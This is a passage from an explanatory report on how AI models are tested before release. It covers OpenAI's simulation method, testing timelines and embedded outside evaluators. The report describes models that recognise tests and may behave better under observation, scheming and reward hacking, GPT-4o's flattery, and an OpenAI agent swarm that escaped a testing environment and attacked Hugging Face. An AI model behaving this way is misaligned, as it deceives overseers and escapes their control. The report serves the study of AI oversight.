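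A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with "Challenging Prompts", a set of hard prompts that had caused problems before and that OpenAI uses in its system cards. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in 7.

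Those 13 cases come from three releases and cover only forbidden content, because the hard prompts do not test for faults such as lying about tools. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the hard prompts were right in two. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had produced any unsafe answers, so the test could not show a change in either direction.

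Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the simulation on 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the simulation was not significantly better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can tell before the release which rates will change, so a developer cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

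To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations. The rates should have matched, so any gap had to come from the simulation software. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between their software and the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

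The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. As with GPT-4 in 2023, knowing a model's name is not enough to predict fully how it will behave.

### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that they do not look like tests. Models can often recognise a test because, for example, it resembles an exam question or requires a file called "solution". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the tester learns only how it behaves under observation. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

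Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether a conversation was a test. They also used monitors to check GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for any thoughts about how somebody was overseeing or scoring it. The table compares real conversations, simulated conversations and two groups of safety tests, one for scheming (secretly working against its developers or users) and one for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

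| Sign of recognition | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can spot a test when asked to look for one, but not that it had this in mind while answering. The other rows are better evidence of that, but they miss any suspicion that does not appear in the written reasoning. None of the three measures shows how differently GPT-5.2 would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. The monitors did judge that thoughts about being tested influenced its decisions far more in the safety tests than in the simulation, but that judgement relied on one model interpreting another's reasoning.

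Simulation is harder with agents, because an unreleased model that edits files or sends messages on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with coding agents. A model shown a real and a simulated version side by side could hardly tell them apart, and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, that figure was only 11.6%.

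### Limits of the method

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it continues to use hard and hostile prompts to look for rare but severe harm. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it could catch a flattering answer but not how a user and a model might encourage each other over the following week. It also relies on old conversations, and people may ask a more capable model for different things.

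A person or an automated check must also recognise the fault. Ordinary flattery is not among the 20 behaviours, so catching GPT-4o's problem would have depended on the automated audit. The evidence for the audit comes from a single case, calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that the audit would have exposed it before release.

OpenAI ran this test itself, using its own models, graders and private data. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the software and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors that had each made their method look better than it was, and published the results for all versions.

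Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation with public data. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use it to detect a large change in a model, but would need the developer's data to measure a small one.

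## How much time testing gets, from GPT-4 to the launches of 2026

OpenAI's simulation using old conversations can prevent harm only if the company runs it before a launch and has time to act on the results. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, but some had only days with o3 in 2025. Outside groups have since had between eight days and three weeks with several OpenAI models. Testing periods have become much shorter, though the drop is probably smaller than the GPT-4 and o3 figures suggest.

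### From six months to a few weeks

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, OpenAI's staff, METR (then ARC Evals) and the more than 50 outside specialists mentioned earlier tested the model. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a person familiar with the work said that testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into testing. At the same pace, a week-long test would have missed them.

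OpenAI was in more of a hurry with later models. Windows Central also describes a 2024 report that the company sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before the safety team had run its tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report, states that testers had only days for o3, released in April 2025. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, drawing on the same report, states that some testers had less than a week.

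The blogger miclchen collected more exact dates for some later models in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using system cards and testers' reports.

| Model | Release | Reported testing period | Whose work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | up to six months | OpenAI's staff and outsiders |
| o3 | April 2025 | days | testers who spoke to the Financial Times |
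| GPT-5 | August 2025 | three weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | two weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | eight days | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |

The rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-4's six months include everyone's work, and OpenAI was still improving the model during that time. Each of the last three rows covers a single outside group, and other people may have tested the same model for longer. For example, more than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks on GPT-5. miclchen does not count Microsoft as independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

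The time left after a test also matters. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found something serious, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or postpone the launch.

OpenAI says the periods are shorter because it has automated much of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten tests that a computer can run and mark, but it helps less with elicitation, where people have to work out how to get the best performance from a new model. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple harnesses, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

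The Decoder describes a similar shortfall in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests, for instance of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, which require custom data, further training of the model and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this further training and that it documents its methods openly. If the report is right, OpenAI cut back on the tests that are hardest to automate.

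Outside access did not shrink steadily from 2023 to 2026. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, says that METR tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to new models since. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were an improvement on that.

### Models in use before their release

These periods end at public release, but a developer's staff often start using a model much earlier. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 before the public could, and the models of 2026 can do far more damage from inside a company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused some training in response. It also tightened internal security around GPT-6 Astra after early evidence of the model's cybersecurity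 capabilities.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the usual outside test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend not only on the model but also on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo wanted to do the work it was recommending, so it was not neutral, but its point about timing is correct. Even six months of tests on a finished model would come too late to prevent an accident during training.

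A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, because the public receives a different version. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Developers probably need to test both the early versions, which could escape from a laboratory, and the final version, which the public will use.

### How long a test lasts

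Testers also need good tests, and a test can take longer to build than it stays useful. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that about 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

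Tier 4 also contained errors for most of that time. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems. The correction came 11 months after Tier 4 launched, and the corrected problems distinguished between the leading models for only about three more months.

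Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, required even more people. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025 with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so those models were bound to score badly at first. Part of the later improvement may reflect this selection, because a model can fail a question once through bad luck and get it right the next time. McFadyen and colleagues found that models do much better on the exam with far larger budgets than usual, so running it thoroughly is also expensive.

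Other tests have also become outdated quickly. Kapoor and colleagues list five popular ones, including SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon suite, that have gained successors within the past two years. Models are already nearing the limit of what some of these successors can measure. Anyone who needs a year to build a test therefore has to design it for models that do not yet exist.

Journal articles take even longer. Nobody seems to have measured the usual delay between a model's release and the first peer-reviewed studies of it, but earlier sections describe three examples. The bar exam paper by Katz and colleagues appeared in a journal 13 months after GPT-4's release, the Oxford medical trial about 21 months after GPT-4o's, and the trial with consultants three years after GPT-4's. Releasing early drafts shortens the delay. Katz's draft came out on the day GPT-4 launched, but it was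 also the one that needed the most correction.

### Why testing falls behind

One reason evaluation lags deployment is that the models have such a wide range of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it connects to. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. The range of uses explains why there will always be some testing left to do after release, but not why testing periods became shorter, since newer models have more uses than GPT-4 did and should need more testing.

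Cost matters more to outsiders than to developers. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat experiments like their App Store test or Anthropic's C compiler hundreds of times, and a university group could not easily pay to do so. But City AM put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in 2025, so the price of a few dozen long tests can hardly have determined how long the company tested o3. It was probably shorter of expert time than of money.

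Competition is a better explanation for the shorter testing times. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These sources were unhappy with the result, and OpenAI does not accept that it sacrificed thoroughness. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since assumed the same pressure in arguing for stricter controls on exports of AI technology to China. He reasons that a secure American lead would give companies room to develop models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

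Developers' secrecy about training data causes a different kind of delay. Researchers spent much of 2023 using dates and popularity counts to infer what GPT-4 had memorised, which OpenAI could have checked directly. Disclosure would have made those studies quicker and more conclusive, but would not have given anyone more time with GPT-4 before its launch.

Few independent groups have the skill to test a leading model. One of them, METR, has tested GPT-4, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's AI law, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Governments have added some capacity. Eleven jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation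 gap*, an article published by the OECD.

Even skilled testers need access to a model, however, and Britain's AI Security Institute could not always get it in 2026. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not receive the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release and had now reversed that decision. The institute had the staff and methods to run the tests throughout, so in this case limited access held up testing more than a shortage of testers did.

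### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has a serious argument for releasing models before testing is complete, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), written shortly after GPT-4's launch, it argued that no amount of laboratory work can predict every way people will use or abuse a model. It therefore planned to release models gradually to wider groups, learn from what happened and improve its safeguards. Gradual release would also give society time to adjust to each improvement, instead of facing a very powerful system all at once.

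Several cases in this report support the premise. Users found errors in GPT-4V's descriptions and noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. OpenAI's simulation of a release works best with recent conversations, which exist only because people were already using earlier models. In a research paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. METR, which tests models before release, also thinks that such testing is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

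But a company can learn from real use without releasing a model to everybody. OpenAI did so in the Be My Eyes trial of GPT-4V. A small trial will miss rare faults, but it limits the damage from common ones. So the argument for gradual release also counts against giving an update to hundreds of millions of users within two days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

To learn from use, a developer also has to look for the right problems, which OpenAI failed to do when it tried out the GPT-4o update on real users. Some failures are too harmful to learn about this way. Flattering answers do limited harm before the company withdraws the update, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them.

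### Models that companies held back in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers sometimes accepted delays. Anthropic did not release its model Mythos to the public after finding that it could detect severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which let several organisations use Mythos to secure their own systems, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes. The project gave Anthropic evidence from real use and gave defenders a chance to fix faults before attackers had a similar tool.

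In June, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the American government. At the government's request, it first released them as a preview to a small group of partners, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not want such previews to become the norm.

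Earlier that month, the Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic complied but objected that the department had cited only a vague risk and had not shown the company a jailbreak that led to harm. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to raise concerns. If Anthropic's account is right, the order shows a drawback of leaving such decisions to officials who do not have to publish their evidence.

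According to InfoCom, Anthropic also postponed the start of pre-training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay.

Developers can therefore delay a release despite competition. But the Mythos and GPT-5.6 cases involved fears about hacking, which governments and large companies take seriously because they could be victims themselves. These cases give less reason to expect a developer to hold back a model because it flatters people or gives poor medical advice.

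### What the law requires

The strongest duty to test is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce any serious risks they find. This duty began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no minimum testing time, so a developer can comply with a short test if it is good enough. The enforcement powers are too new to have had much visible effect on how long developers test.

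Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In 2026 it renegotiated them and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with weaker safeguards so the center can test for capabilities that the safeguards might hide, The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. The center still has no permanent legal standing, and a later administration could close it or change its purpose.

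In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test leading models. The White House had finalised the framework, with a focus on hacking, by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

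American states have gone further, though mostly by requiring disclosure instead of tests. Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives an overview:

| State | Main duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Duties under the RAISE Act, modelled partly on California's | January 2027 |
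| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | 2028 |

California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies powers to verify what they claim. *Trust but Verify* defends this as a way to gather evidence before fixing detailed rules that new models could soon make obsolete. But a state can verify only what it has the experts to examine. Illinois's audits should help, but they check whether a developer has met its obligations, not necessarily what its model can do. They also begin more than a year after New York's law, and developers will have released several more generations of models by then.

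### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This access could solve two of the problems described above, because evaluators would see models before release and could examine how the companies use them internally.

A team from METR started work at Anthropic the following month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions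 in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since training details may be both commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks. But the companies also choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be chosen again a reason to soften their criticism.

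OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
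- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests to find what they miss.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Both projects are much longer than the eight days SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what their work requires. Access to checkpoints is not new, since METR and SecureBio had already received checkpoints of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

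Critics object that this is still far less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone who wanted to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

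Zvi Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 Astra reviewer mentioned earlier, reaches a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the investigations are valuable, but finds that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also quotes Apollo's publishing terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

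### Proposals since October 2026

None of these schemes requires an American developer to wait for outside test results. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would make testing mandatory for the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

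Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. This threshold would protect developers from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic says it received in June. But the government would need positive evidence of a catastrophic risk, so a failed or unfinished test would not be enough to stop a release. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

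BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security and agreed to permit some independent testing. Six governments also signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement. California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

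On 30 November, Amodei went further than the draft bill. He proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and risk assessments that cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to InfoCom. After training a more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. That would give evaluators a fixed period to test the model while it was still inside the company. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, which is less time than METR had with GPT-5.
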